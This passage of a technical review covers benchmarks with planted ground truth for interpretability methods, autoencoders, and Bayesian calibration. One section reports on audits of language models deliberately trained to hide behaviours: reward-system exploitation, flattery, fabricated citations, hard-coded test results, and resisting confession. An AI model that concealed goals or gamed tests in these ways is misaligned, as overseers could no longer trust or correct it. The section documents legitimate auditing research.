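A randomization test can show that an explanation doesn't depend on the network, but not that the explanation is right. To test whether it is right, researchers tried to build datasets in which they knew what the network was using. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained networks with known differences in how much each feature mattered, and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) used pictures of birds and dogs in which the background always matched the animal, and treated the background as the correct explanation.

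*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) showed that this answer key was invalid. A network trained on the bird and dog pictures could classify them accurately using the background, the animal, or both, so a map that highlighted the dog might have been correct. The paper found a similar flaw in Yang's benchmark. Both are failures of identifiability, as when the more detailed response in a preference dataset is always the longer one.

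Zhou and colleagues fixed the problem in two steps. They first kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, so that no network could expect to exceed an accuracy of

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

by using the original image. At $r = 0.5$, the original image is useless. They then altered each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive one. A network whose expected accuracy is above $p^*$ must be using the alteration.

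In one study, researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, using images with random labels and one of five alterations, and 70 of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%. For those 70, nearly all of a saliency map's score should fall in the altered region. SHAP, the best method, put an average of 69% there. The region covered about 40% of the image, so a random map would have put 40% there. SHAP therefore closed only about half of the gap between a random map and a perfect one. It also worked better on more visible watermarks, which people are more likely to notice without help.

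Attention weights did even worse. These numbers describe how much a network draws on each word, and researchers often read them as explanations. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" or "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network's accuracy was above 97%, so it had learned to use these words. They made up 7.9% of the text but received only 8.6% of the attention. This failure would have been hard to see without a planted answer, because attention to a word like "delicious" in a real review looks sensible.

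Rationale models, which select a few words and classify the review from those alone, did almost perfectly on this test. Zhou and colleagues then added decoys by making the articles random in one half of each review, while those in the other half still followed the label. One type of rationale model missed some of the informative articles and selected decoys instead. The original test had been too easy because any article was a correct answer.

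This design is the closest of these to planting a preference. A tester could pick the winner of each pair at random, then edit both responses so that only the winner follows the planted principle. Nothing in the original responses would predict the labels, so accuracy reliably above 50% on new pairs would have to come from the edits. But the edits may also change length or style, so the accuracy could come from those changes rather than from the principle. The tester could also add decoys. For example, if the planted principle is to prefer responses that apologize to the user, the tester could add apologies between fictional characters to responses at random.

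Zhou and colleagues also tested cases in which the original image and the alteration both predict the label. They divided the credit using Shapley values, which average the accuracy a feature adds on its own and the accuracy it adds when the other feature is already available. For a nearly perfect network, the alteration should get at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. Many maps gave it less.

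This way of dividing credit is less suitable for planted principles. Suppose an error-free labeler follows detail, and length chooses the same response on 90% of pairs. Detail alone gives an accuracy of 100%, length alone 90%, and guessing 50%. Their Shapley values are

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-0.9)\big]=0.3 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\big[(0.9-0.5)+(1-1)\big]=0.2,$$

so length gets 40% of the credit even though the labeler never considered it. That may be a fair account of what predicts the labels, but it is a poor account of what produced them.

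### Programs compiled into networks

When researchers alter an image, they know what a network uses but not how it uses it. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, so that every step of the computation is known. The paper presents this as a way to calibrate interpretability methods, but concedes that nobody is likely ever to compile a full language model.

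Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to recover programs from compiled transformer weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals. Equivalence is good enough for a decompiler because equivalent programs give the same output for every input. But a reported principle that matches a planted one on one set of pairs may not match it on others.

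Thurnherr and Riesen note that compiled weights have a simple form that their decompiler could read. This simplicity is also the main objection to *Tracr* as a test, since ordinary training produces much messier weights. *InterpBench* (2024) addressed the objection with 85 transformers trained so that particular parts of each network carry out particular steps of a *Tracr* program. It also includes a transformer trained to follow a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2.

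Labels from a word-counting program follow a known rule exactly, as compiled weights do. A tester who wants labels with some errors could train a small reward model on them and use it to label new pairs. The model's mistakes would probably fall mostly on pairs that are hard to judge, which is more realistic than flipping labels at random. The tester would have to measure how often the model's labels agree with the planted principle, because the model might have learned to count something else.

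### Sparse autoencoders on known features

Interpretability researchers apply sparse autoencoders to a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word. The theory is that the network represents each concept as a direction, represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and uses only a few at a time. An autoencoder that rebuilds the activations from a few directions should therefore find those concepts. WIMHF applies the same method to the differences between response embeddings.

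In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations for which the theory is true. They built each activation from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct settings for the total number of features and the number to use at a time.

When every feature was equally common, one of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation in the data. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only three of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.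 On real activations, where nobody knows the true features, explaining 71% of the variation would have looked like success.

Equal frequencies made the test far too easy for TopK. Findeis and colleagues' synthetic preference datasets also have equal frequencies. A tester should make some planted principles much rarer than others.

WIMHF has an easier task in one respect because it learns only 32 features and doesn't have to separate thousands of overlapping directions. But its autoencoder is also trained to reduce reconstruction error, which favors common differences between responses. A difference that appears in 1% of pairs may not get one of the 32 features, however strongly the labelers care about it.

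Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only with a broader one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They scored how well each learned feature detects its closest true feature. The best autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regressions trained on the true labels. The autoencoders had no labels, so they shouldn't be expected to match the regressions. They also had room for only 4,096 features, a limit chosen to imitate real use.

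More worryingly, anyone who chose an autoencoder by reconstruction alone would have picked the wrong one. Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the data best but found poor features, while Matryoshka autoencoders found the best features despite poor reconstruction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved but the features it found got worse, apparently because it exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

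Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an autoencoder that fails on the artificial data is unlikely to work on a real language model, because the artificial data satisfies the theory perfectly. Success would be weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate, and nobody knows the right settings for the properties they did simulate.

### Giving a benchmark the perfect answer

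Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers rank autoencoders with indirect scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested some of these scores on the artificial features above. He trained 35 autoencoders and checked whether the scores agreed with how closely each one's features matched the true ones. He also built a perfect autoencoder directly from the true features.

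Sparse probing picks out a few features and tests how well they identify a concept. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained only on male doctors and female nurses, and measures how much deleting the features linked to gender reduces the bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether deleting features damages the classifier for one category without damaging others. The table gives each score's rank correlation with true quality, using the fewest and the most features reported for that score.

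| Score | Fewest features | Most features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, on combinations of true features | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.64 |

With the most features, better autoencoders tended to get worse SCR scores. At SCR's standard setting, the correlation was 0.65 (the other column), but SCR still ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. A correlation across imperfect autoencoders couldn't have revealed this. Sparse probing did better, but in its easiest task almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

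Some of the problems were visible without planted features. On a real language model, SCR and TPP scores at the largest setting fell as the autoencoders trained, which would imply that training makes them worse. But a score that rises steadily during training can still measure the wrong thing, so checking whether scores improve with training can only rule scores out.

Henneking and Beger also scored a perfect answer, when they had their judge compare the planted constitution with itself.

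Chanin had to leave out the score for LLM-written descriptions of features, because the artificial features were random directions with no meaning in English. WIMHF depends on such descriptions, so it also needs tests with real text.

### Random directions and simple rivals

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions partly fixed at random values. In one version, each direction could move during training but had to stay close to its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). This version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well an LLM's description predicted when a feature was active, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

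That baseline is less random than it sounds, because the constraint leaves a lot of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

Completely fixed directions are a stricter baseline, and they did worse on most measures. They explained 58% of the variation, against 85% for an ordinary autoencoder, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 for editing facts, against 0.72 to 0.74. But in one sparse probing setting, fixed random directions and ordinary ones both scored 0.70. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by luck.

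WIMHF has only 32 features, so it has far fewer chances to produce one that looks meaningful by luck. Still, a tester could replace its learned directions with random ones, run the remaining steps, and count how many features get both a reliable description and a significant coefficient.

Comparing a method with simple baselines matters as much as comparing it with random ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with known yes-or-no labels and trained classifiers on a language model's activations. They tested whether results improved when they added a classifier using autoencoder features to a set of five standard methods and picked the best method on validation data. They picked the autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average accuracy on new data fell slightly. Adding it also didn't help when data was scarce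 or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the autoencoder classifier did no better with noisy labels and often generalized worse to new kinds of text.

An earlier positive result for autoencoder classifiers depended on a weak baseline. On 19.6% of datasets, autoencoder classifiers that combined information from every word beat standard classifiers that used only the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the standard classifiers use every word too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

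Their results are only partly relevant to WIMHF, which is meant to suggest explanations nobody has thought of, not to detect a concept someone has already named. Kantamneni and colleagues grant that splitting a classifier into separate features can be an advantage. But one of their examples shows that a description can pass every check on the data at hand and still be too broad. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" identified the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after they translated the text into French.

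### Probing for a known feedback signal

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, studied a case closer to preference data, in which they set the feedback themselves. They trained three small language models to write positive movie reviews, calculating the reward from a published list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. They then trained a probe, a simple model that takes activations as input, to estimate how much reward each language model had learned to associate with each word.

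The estimates barely matched the list. Kendall's tau, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.093 for the best of the three models. That corresponds to putting about 55% of word pairs in the right order. For one model, the probe gave "precious" a score of −0.81, although the word's true rating was 2.7.

For the best model, the probe got the sign right for 82% of positive words and 91% of negative words. This accuracy is hard to reconcile with such a low tau, because a probe that distinguishes them this well should also rank most positive words above the negative ones. The accuracy and tau may have been computed on different sets of words.

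Probes were at least 99.8% accurate on two further tasks, which used real preference data about helpful and toxic responses, but this time the test was too easy. An LLM had rewritten texts to be clearly good or clearly bad, and a single direction accounted for 97% of the variation in the probe's input. A probe could reach that accuracy by detecting toxic language, whether or not training had taught the model anything about feedback. Running the same probe on the model before training would show how much of the accuracy doesn't depend on training.

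The low scores on the word list are also ambiguous, because Marks and colleagues knew which reward they had used but not how much of it the models had learned. The probe did better on words that the trained model used more often, which suggests that the models never learned the ratings of rarer words. Researchers can check a method's results against a planted reward or principle only if the training or labeling actually followed it.

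### Models trained to hide a behavior

Later experiments planted behaviors that testers could confirm by talking to the model. In 2025, a team led by Samuel Marks (not the Marks mentioned earlier) trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that goal. Three of four teams of human auditors found the goal. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model with one hidden goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can't repeat such a test once they know the answer.

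*AuditBench* uses an AI agent instead of human auditors and 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests or making up citations. They trained each behavior into models using either example conversations or documents that describe the behavior. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. Before any audit, they checked that every model showed its behavior more strongly than the original model did.

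The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. With ordinary conversation alone, the ten guesses included a correct one in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, without the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

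The agent's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behavior. Averaged across tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On that group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with conversation alone. With the best tool, it found 86.6% of the behaviors in the easiest group, probably because plain-text continuation resembles the documents those models had trained on. A benchmark with only those models would have greatly overstated how well that tool works.

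The known answers also helped locate the failures. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder correctly returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never guessed the behavior. If the flaw had been unknown, nobody could have told whether the autoencoder had missed the evidence or the agent had misread it. Preference-explanation methods have the same two stages. If WIMHF misses a planted principle, a tester can check whether any of its 32 features tracks that principle. If one does, the mistake is in the description or the regression.

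The scoring is generous because an agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses is correct, with no penalty for the other nine. Some behaviors, such as flattery, are also common enough in chatbots that an agent might guess them without asking any questions. A no-data baseline of ten guesses, made before the investigation starts, would measure how often this happens. The scoring can also be too strict, because the original model had quirks of its own and an agent may correctly report one that nobody planted.

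Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even their harder models may be too easy. Training on one narrow behavior can leave clear traces inside a network, while a flaw that emerges gradually from ordinary training may leave more diffuse ones. They recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which way best resembles a real case. For preference data, that means planting the same principle by relabeling real pairs, editing responses, and writing new ones. A method deserves more trust if it finds the principle in all three cases.

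## Simulation-based calibration

Some methods report uncertainty, for example as a margin of error on each principle's weight. A tester can then check the uncertainty as well as the estimate. If a method gives 90% intervals, about 90% of them should contain the planted weight. Simulation-based calibration is a general statistical procedure for such checks, in which the tester plants many different answers instead of one.

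### Why one planted value isn't enough

In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* is a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity before anyone sees the data. The *posterior* is the distribution after taking the data into account. For a weight $w$ and labels $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w \mid y) \propto p(y \mid w)\,p(w),$$

where $p(w)$ is the prior and $p(y \mid w)$, the likelihood, is the probability of the labels if the weight is $w$. For most models nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so a program generates a sample of values, called posterior draws, that should follow it. If the program has a bug or uses a poor approximation, the draws may be wrong without looking wrong.

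The obvious test is to plant one value and see whether the posterior lands near it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, show how this can mislead. In their example, an unknown mean has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single measurement of it has an error with variance 1. The true mean is 0, but the measurement happens to be 2.1, which is unusual but possible. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the true value is about 1.5 standard deviations away. A faulty program that sets both variances to 10 gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.24, which puts the true value within half a standard deviation. The faulty program therefore appears to do better. (The paper gives the standard deviations as 0.5 and 5, but those are the variances.)

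Their procedure plants many values:

1. Draw a weight from the prior.
2. Simulate labels with that weight.
3. Run the program on the labels to get $L$ posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are below the planted weight. This count, from 0 to $L$, is the weight's *rank*.

The tester repeats these steps many times and plots a histogram of the ranks. If the program is correct, every rank is equally likely.

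### Why the ranks are uniform

Given the simulated labels, the planted weight follows the posterior by definition, and a correct program's $L$ draws follow the same distribution. The planted weight and the draws are then $L+1$ independent values from one distribution, so the planted weight is equally likely to have any rank among them, from smallest to largest.

Talts and colleagues prove this with a short calculation. Let $p$ be the share of the posterior that lies below the planted weight. Each draw falls below the planted weight with probability $p$, so the rank has a binomial distribution. Since the planted weight itself follows the posterior, $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging over $p$ gives

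$$P(\text{rank}=r)=\int_0^1 \binom{L}{r}p^r(1-p)^{L-r}\,dp=\frac{L!}{r!\,(L-r)!}\cdot\frac{r!\,(L-r)!}{(L+1)!}=\frac{1}{L+1}.$$

When the histogram isn't flat, its shape helps to identify the problem:

- A U shape means the posteriors are too narrow. The planted weight falls outside the bulk of the draws too often, so the program is overconfident.
- A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide.
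- A slope means the posteriors are biased. If the draws are too low, the planted weight tends to rank high, so the histogram rises to the right.

Spikes at the ends can also have a less serious cause, which is that many programs produce each draw by modifying the previous one. Neighboring draws are then similar and tend to fall on the same side of the planted weight. Talts and colleagues recommend keeping only some of the draws, such as every tenth, so that those kept are nearly independent.

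### An example with two principles

Suppose a labeler follows the Bradley–Terry model with one weight for detail and one for politeness. The gap in scores is the total weight of the principles favoring response A minus the total weight of those favoring B. Each weight has a standard normal prior, so a labeler may like or dislike either quality. The tester has 200 pairs, and the principles conflict on half of them.

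In the first simulation, the tester draws weights of 0.8 for detail and −0.3 for politeness. If A is more detailed and less polite, the gap in scores is 1.1 and A wins 75% of the time. If A is more detailed and more polite, the gap is 0.5 and A wins 62% of the time. The tester simulates all 200 labels, runs the program and collects 99 posterior draws. If 71 of the draws for detail are below 0.8, the rank is 71.

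The tester does this 1,000 times with new weights each time. With 99 draws there are 100 possible ranks, which fit evenly into 20 bins of five. Each bin should hold 50 of the 1,000 ranks, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 7.$$

If the program is correct, a given bin will hold between about 33 and 69 ranks in 99% of tests. With 20 bins, there is still roughly an 18% chance that at least one falls outside this range.

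Some common errors would stand out clearly. Suppose the tester adds a copy of every pair with the responses swapped, to cancel position effects, and the program treats the copies as new evidence. The posteriors will then be too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. If the posteriors are close to normal, the expected counts are roughly:

| Error | Lowest bin | Each middle bin | Highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|
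| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Program counts every pair twice | 120 | 35 | 120 |
| Posteriors twice as wide as they should be | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Posteriors too low by half a standard deviation | 16 | 44 | 124 |

Small errors are harder to see in a histogram. Posteriors that are 5% too narrow would put about 59 ranks in each end bin, which could easily happen by chance. A plot of the cumulative distribution of ranks is more sensitive. Talts and colleagues used one to check INLA, a fast approximation, on a model of HIV rates in Kenya. The histogram from 1,000 simulations looked fine, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks.

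The procedure's main drawback is that it requires fitting the model hundreds or thousands of times. The fits can run in parallel, though, and a few are enough to catch gross errors.

### Programs that ignore the labels

A program can pass simulation-based calibration without learning anything from the labels. If it ignores them and returns draws from the prior, the ranks are still uniform, because the planted weight also comes from the prior.

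Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that this kind of check can catch a program that returns draws from the prior, if the tester ranks a quantity that depends on the labels as well as the weights. Many researchers had thought this impossible. The paper recommends ranking the likelihood of the whole dataset. For each simulation, the tester computes the probability of the labels under the planted weights and under each posterior draw, then ranks the planted weights by that probability. With a correct program the ranks are still uniform, for the same reason as before. But if the draws come from the prior, the planted weights will nearly always give the labels a higher probability than the draws do, so most of the ranks will be near the top.

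They tried this on a model with two unknown means and three observations. When the program returned the prior, the ranks of the means looked fine, but the ranks of the likelihood showed the error after a handful of simulations. When the program ignored only the first observation, the likelihood showed the error after about 20 simulations. With one of twenty observations ignored, the likelihood of the whole dataset showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations, while the likelihood of the ignored observation alone showed the error fairly quickly. A tester who suspects that a program mishandles certain pairs, such as those with very long responses, should therefore also rank the likelihood of just those pairs.

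Checking the likelihood can also reveal when a program estimates each weight correctly but gets the relationship between them wrong. If detail and politeness usually favor the same response, the labels constrain the sum of the two weights much more than either weight alone, so a draw with a high weight for detail should usually have a low weight for politeness. A program that draws the weights independently would pass a check on each weight separately. In a similar test by Modrák and colleagues, the likelihood was the first quantity to show a serious problem, and the sum and difference of the two unknowns also showed it fairly quickly.

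No fixed set of quantities is guaranteed to catch every error. Modrák and colleagues prove that for every wrong posterior there is a quantity that exposes it, but the one they construct requires knowing the correct posterior. Adding more quantities also raises the chance of a false alarm. The likelihood isn't always the quickest way to find an error. When Modrák and colleagues tested a program with a mistake in one exponent, two other quantities revealed it much sooner.

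Errors can also cancel out. If a program's estimates are too high for labelers who care a lot about detail and too low for those who don't, the combined histogram may look flat. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by testing only values that are plausible given the data at hand. For preference data, the tester would fit the model to the human labels, draw weights from the posterior, and simulate new labels with those weights. The tester would then refit the model to the real and simulated labels together and rank those weights as usual. In one of the paper's examples, with 50 groups of five observations, the ordinary check found no problem even after many simulations, but this version did.

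### Calibration and accuracy

A calibrated method can still be of little use, because a very wide posterior can be perfectly calibrated. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) gives an example from a model of decisions under uncertainty, with parameters for a person's beliefs, their utilities, and how reliably they pick the option with the highest expected utility. In 999 simulations, the ranks were consistent with a uniform distribution for all three kinds of parameter. But the simulated choices gave good estimates only of reliability. The estimates of beliefs and utilities remained vague because different combinations of them lead to almost the same choices.

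Helzner then replaced half of the 50 choices with ones where the person knows the odds. In theory this makes the utilities identifiable, but it narrowed their intervals by only 0.8%. Identifiability guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data, so 50 choices can still leave the utilities uncertain.

The same thing happens with two principles that mostly agree. Suppose detail and politeness favor the same response in 190 of 200 pairs, with the priors from the example above. At best, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.14 for the sum of the weights and about 0.58 for their difference, compared with 1.41 for both under the prior. A correct program will pass the calibration check, with intervals wide enough to reflect that the labels don't determine which principle matters more. A tester should therefore report how much narrower the posterior is than the prior, alongside the histogram.

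When a method can't be perfectly calibrated, underconfidence may be better than overconfidence. Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, argue that wrongly ruling out a plausible value can misdirect research, while failing to rule out an implausible one does much less harm. They call a method conservative if, at every confidence level, its intervals contain the true value at least as often as that level states. For preference data, a conservative method might report "detail or length" when it could have ruled out length, while an overconfident one might rule out detail when detail was the planted principle.

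### When the simulated labeler is wrong

Simulation-based calibration tests whether a program's inferences from simulated labels are correct. As Talts and colleagues stress, it can't show that the model describes real data. If human labelers don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, a program can pass every check and still produce misleading results about them.

A labeler with a single principle of weight 2 would follow it on 88% of pairs. If 10% of the labels flip at random, perhaps because the labeler sometimes clicks the wrong button, the labels match the principle on 80% of pairs. A Bradley–Terry model without random flips can reproduce that 80%, but only with a weight of 1.42. With 200 pairs, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the true weight is more than three standard deviations above that estimate.

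*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about scientific simulators, which may be able to reproduce the real data and still give biased estimates. The paper corrects the posterior using a small set of real cases with known true parameters, but human preference data has no such cases.

A tester can find out how much a particular mismatch matters by simulating labels with one model and fitting another. Martin and Mortlock (2025), in *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy*, did this for two methods of fitting a line to data, one that assumes normally distributed scatter and one that allows for more frequent extreme values. They generated 400 datasets with an outlier and ranked the true values as usual. Only the first method gave biased slopes and intercepts. Both overestimated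 the scatter, but the second did so by less. A tester could similarly simulate labels with random flips, or with a principle that applies only to some prompts, and check which estimates stay accurate.

The histogram is harder to interpret in such a test. In the example with random flips, the estimate is too low for a planted weight of 2 and too high for a planted weight of −2. The ranks therefore collect at both ends, which looks like overconfidence even though the main problem is a bias toward zero. If the tester ranks the absolute value of the weight instead, the histogram slopes and the bias becomes visible.

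### Methods that return text

All of this requires a method that returns numbers, but ICAI returns a list of sentences with no probability that each one is right. Nobody appears to have tested whether a preference-explanation method is calibrated over many random constitutions, so the following design is a proposal.

The tester starts with a pool of, say, 20 principles, draws three at random, relabels real pairs with them and runs the method. The method must give a probability that each principle it reports is one of the three. After many repetitions with new draws, the tester collects every principle reported with about 80% confidence and counts how many were correct. If the method is calibrated, about 80% of them should be correct. Someone who keeps only principles with at least 80% confidence can then expect no more than a fifth of them to be wrong. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior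 Sampling* (2026) derives a similar guarantee for the individual claims in a generated text.

In simple cases, the tester can calculate the right confidence exactly. Suppose the tester plants either detail or length, with equal probability, and the labeler errs on 20% of pairs. The dataset contains five discriminating pairs, of which $k$ favor detail. The odds that the tester planted detail are then

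$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{k-(5-k)} = 4^{\,2k-5}.$$

A 3–2 split in favor of detail gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80% confidence. A 4–1 split gives odds of 64 to 1, or 98%.

In *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) introduced a method that could be tested this way, though they haven't applied it to preference data. It keeps several hypotheses written in English, uses an LLM to revise them, and in one version weights each by how well it predicts the labels. In one task, the method had to discover that a label depends on whether the sum of a number's digits is even. The weighted version reached 100% accuracy in every run, while a simple vote among five single hypotheses from an earlier method averaged 67%.

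These weights may not be well calibrated. For classification, the formula assumes that a correct hypothesis mispredicts 5% of labels. If the real error rate is 20%, a 3–2 split would give odds of 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, when the correct confidence is 80%. The other version, which accepts or rejects each revision, leaves out two terms of the standard formula because nobody can compute the probability that an LLM would write a given hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this version only approximates the posterior. A calibration test would show how much these shortcuts affect calibration.

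Getting probabilities out of ICAI would be harder. A tester could ask the LLM how confident it is in each principle, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that LLMs are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks. Another option is to run ICAI ten times on the same labels and count how often each principle appears, but that measures how stable the output is, not how likely it is to be right. If the LLM proposed helpfulness whatever the labels were, helpfulness would get a confidence of 100%.

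A method that ignores the labels could pass this test, just as it could pass the check on numerical weights. With three planted principles out of 20, it could give every principle a confidence of 15% and be perfectly calibrated. To catch this, the tester can look separately at the principles that match the labels well. More than 15% of those will be planted, so the method's confidence in them will be too low.

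The prior is another difficulty. If the tester draws all 20 principles equally often, a preference for lemon ice cream is as likely as a preference for helpfulness. An LLM would expect helpfulness to be far more common, so its confidence would be off even if it weighed the labels correctly. Talts and colleagues found a similar effect with a numerical model. When they simulated data with a much wider prior than the program assumed, the histogram was U-shaped although the computation was sound. The tester could avoid this mismatch by telling the method which principles are in the pool and how likely each is to be drawn. But the results would then apply only to that pool, and nobody knows the right pool for human labelers.

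Finally, a person or an LLM has to judge whether each reported sentence matches a planted principle. If an LLM judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches and makes no other mistakes, a perfectly calibrated method will appear to be right only 72% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Having the method choose from the fixed pool of principles removes this problem, but then the test no longer covers how the method puts principles into words.

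The closest completed work, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), also uses a fixed set of answers, with the possible meanings listed in advance. It converts a language model's probabilities for different continuations into probabilities for those meanings, then adjusts them to match posteriors that can be calculated exactly. In two controlled experiments, sets of answers designed to contain the truth 90% of the time did so in 94% and 90% of new cases. Probabilities from continuations were also more accurate than the ones the model wrote out when asked. The paper cautions that these results don't validate the method for free-form text.

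The cost depends mostly on how many constitutions the tester plants. If each run yields one principle with about 80% confidence, 100 constitutions would be enough to estimate the share of correct principles to within about four percentage points (one standard deviation). The tester could then detect a method that is right only 65% of the time, but not one that is right 77% of the time. Running ICAI ten times per constitution to estimate its confidence would take 1,000 runs. If a run on 30 pairs costs 15 cents, the total would be $150. With 500 pairs it would be at least $2,500, and more if the number of candidate principles also grows. Zhang and colleagues' method provides its own probabilities, so it needs only one run per constitution. Its simpler version makes three LLM calls per hypothesis at each step, so with ten hypotheses and 50 steps, 100 constitutions would take 150,000 calls.

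A tester with less money could plant principles that a program can apply, then calculate the exact posterior for each dataset, as in the example with five discriminating pairs. Comparing the method's confidence with that posterior takes far fewer runs than waiting for the share of correct answers to stabilize.

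## From planted principles to human feedback

Researchers plant principles because they want to know whether to trust a method's results on human choices. That trust depends on two premises:

- The method recovers principles that a tester planted.
- Human feedback resembles the planted data in every way that affects the method.

If a method can recover principles planted in synthetic data, and human feedback resembles that data, the method should also recover the principles behind human feedback. Synthetic tests can support the claim about recovery, but the claim about resemblance needs evidence from people. The resemblance doesn't have to be complete. For example, a program labels a pair much faster than a person does, but speed can't affect a method that uses only the labels.

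### How human choices may differ

A planted principle usually works the same way throughout a dataset, while human preferences vary with the setting. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raise a response's predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lower it on hh-rlhf. A method applied to a mixture of these datasets might find no preference about jokes. People also disagree within a dataset. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points, yet an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

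Some principles that people hold rarely affect their choices. Bell and colleagues compared annotators' reasons for their HelpSteer2 choices with PRISM participants' statements about how AI should behave in general. The annotators mostly cited direct, helpful answers, while the PRISM participants mentioned tone, fairness and safety much more often. If a model is already safe, annotators seldom see an unsafe response to reject, so even a perfect explanation of their choices would omit some of what they care about.

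The formula that turns principles into choices may also be wrong. Researchers who train simulated robots often assume that people prefer whichever clip of behavior earns more total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example of two clips that each lose two points. The usual formula treats them as equal, although most people would probably prefer the one with better moves. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that a formula based on how far each clip falls short of the best possible behavior fits human choices better.

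Human errors may follow a pattern, too. Suppose people want detail but often mistake a long, padded response for a detailed one. Detail and length favor different responses in 200 of 1,000 pairs, and people pick the longer response in 140 of those. If they make no other mistakes, detail matches 86% of their choices and length matches 94%. If the same number of errors were scattered at random, detail would still match 86%, but length would match only about 72%. So two groups of labelers with the same error rate can make different principles look best, and collecting more labels won't fix this.

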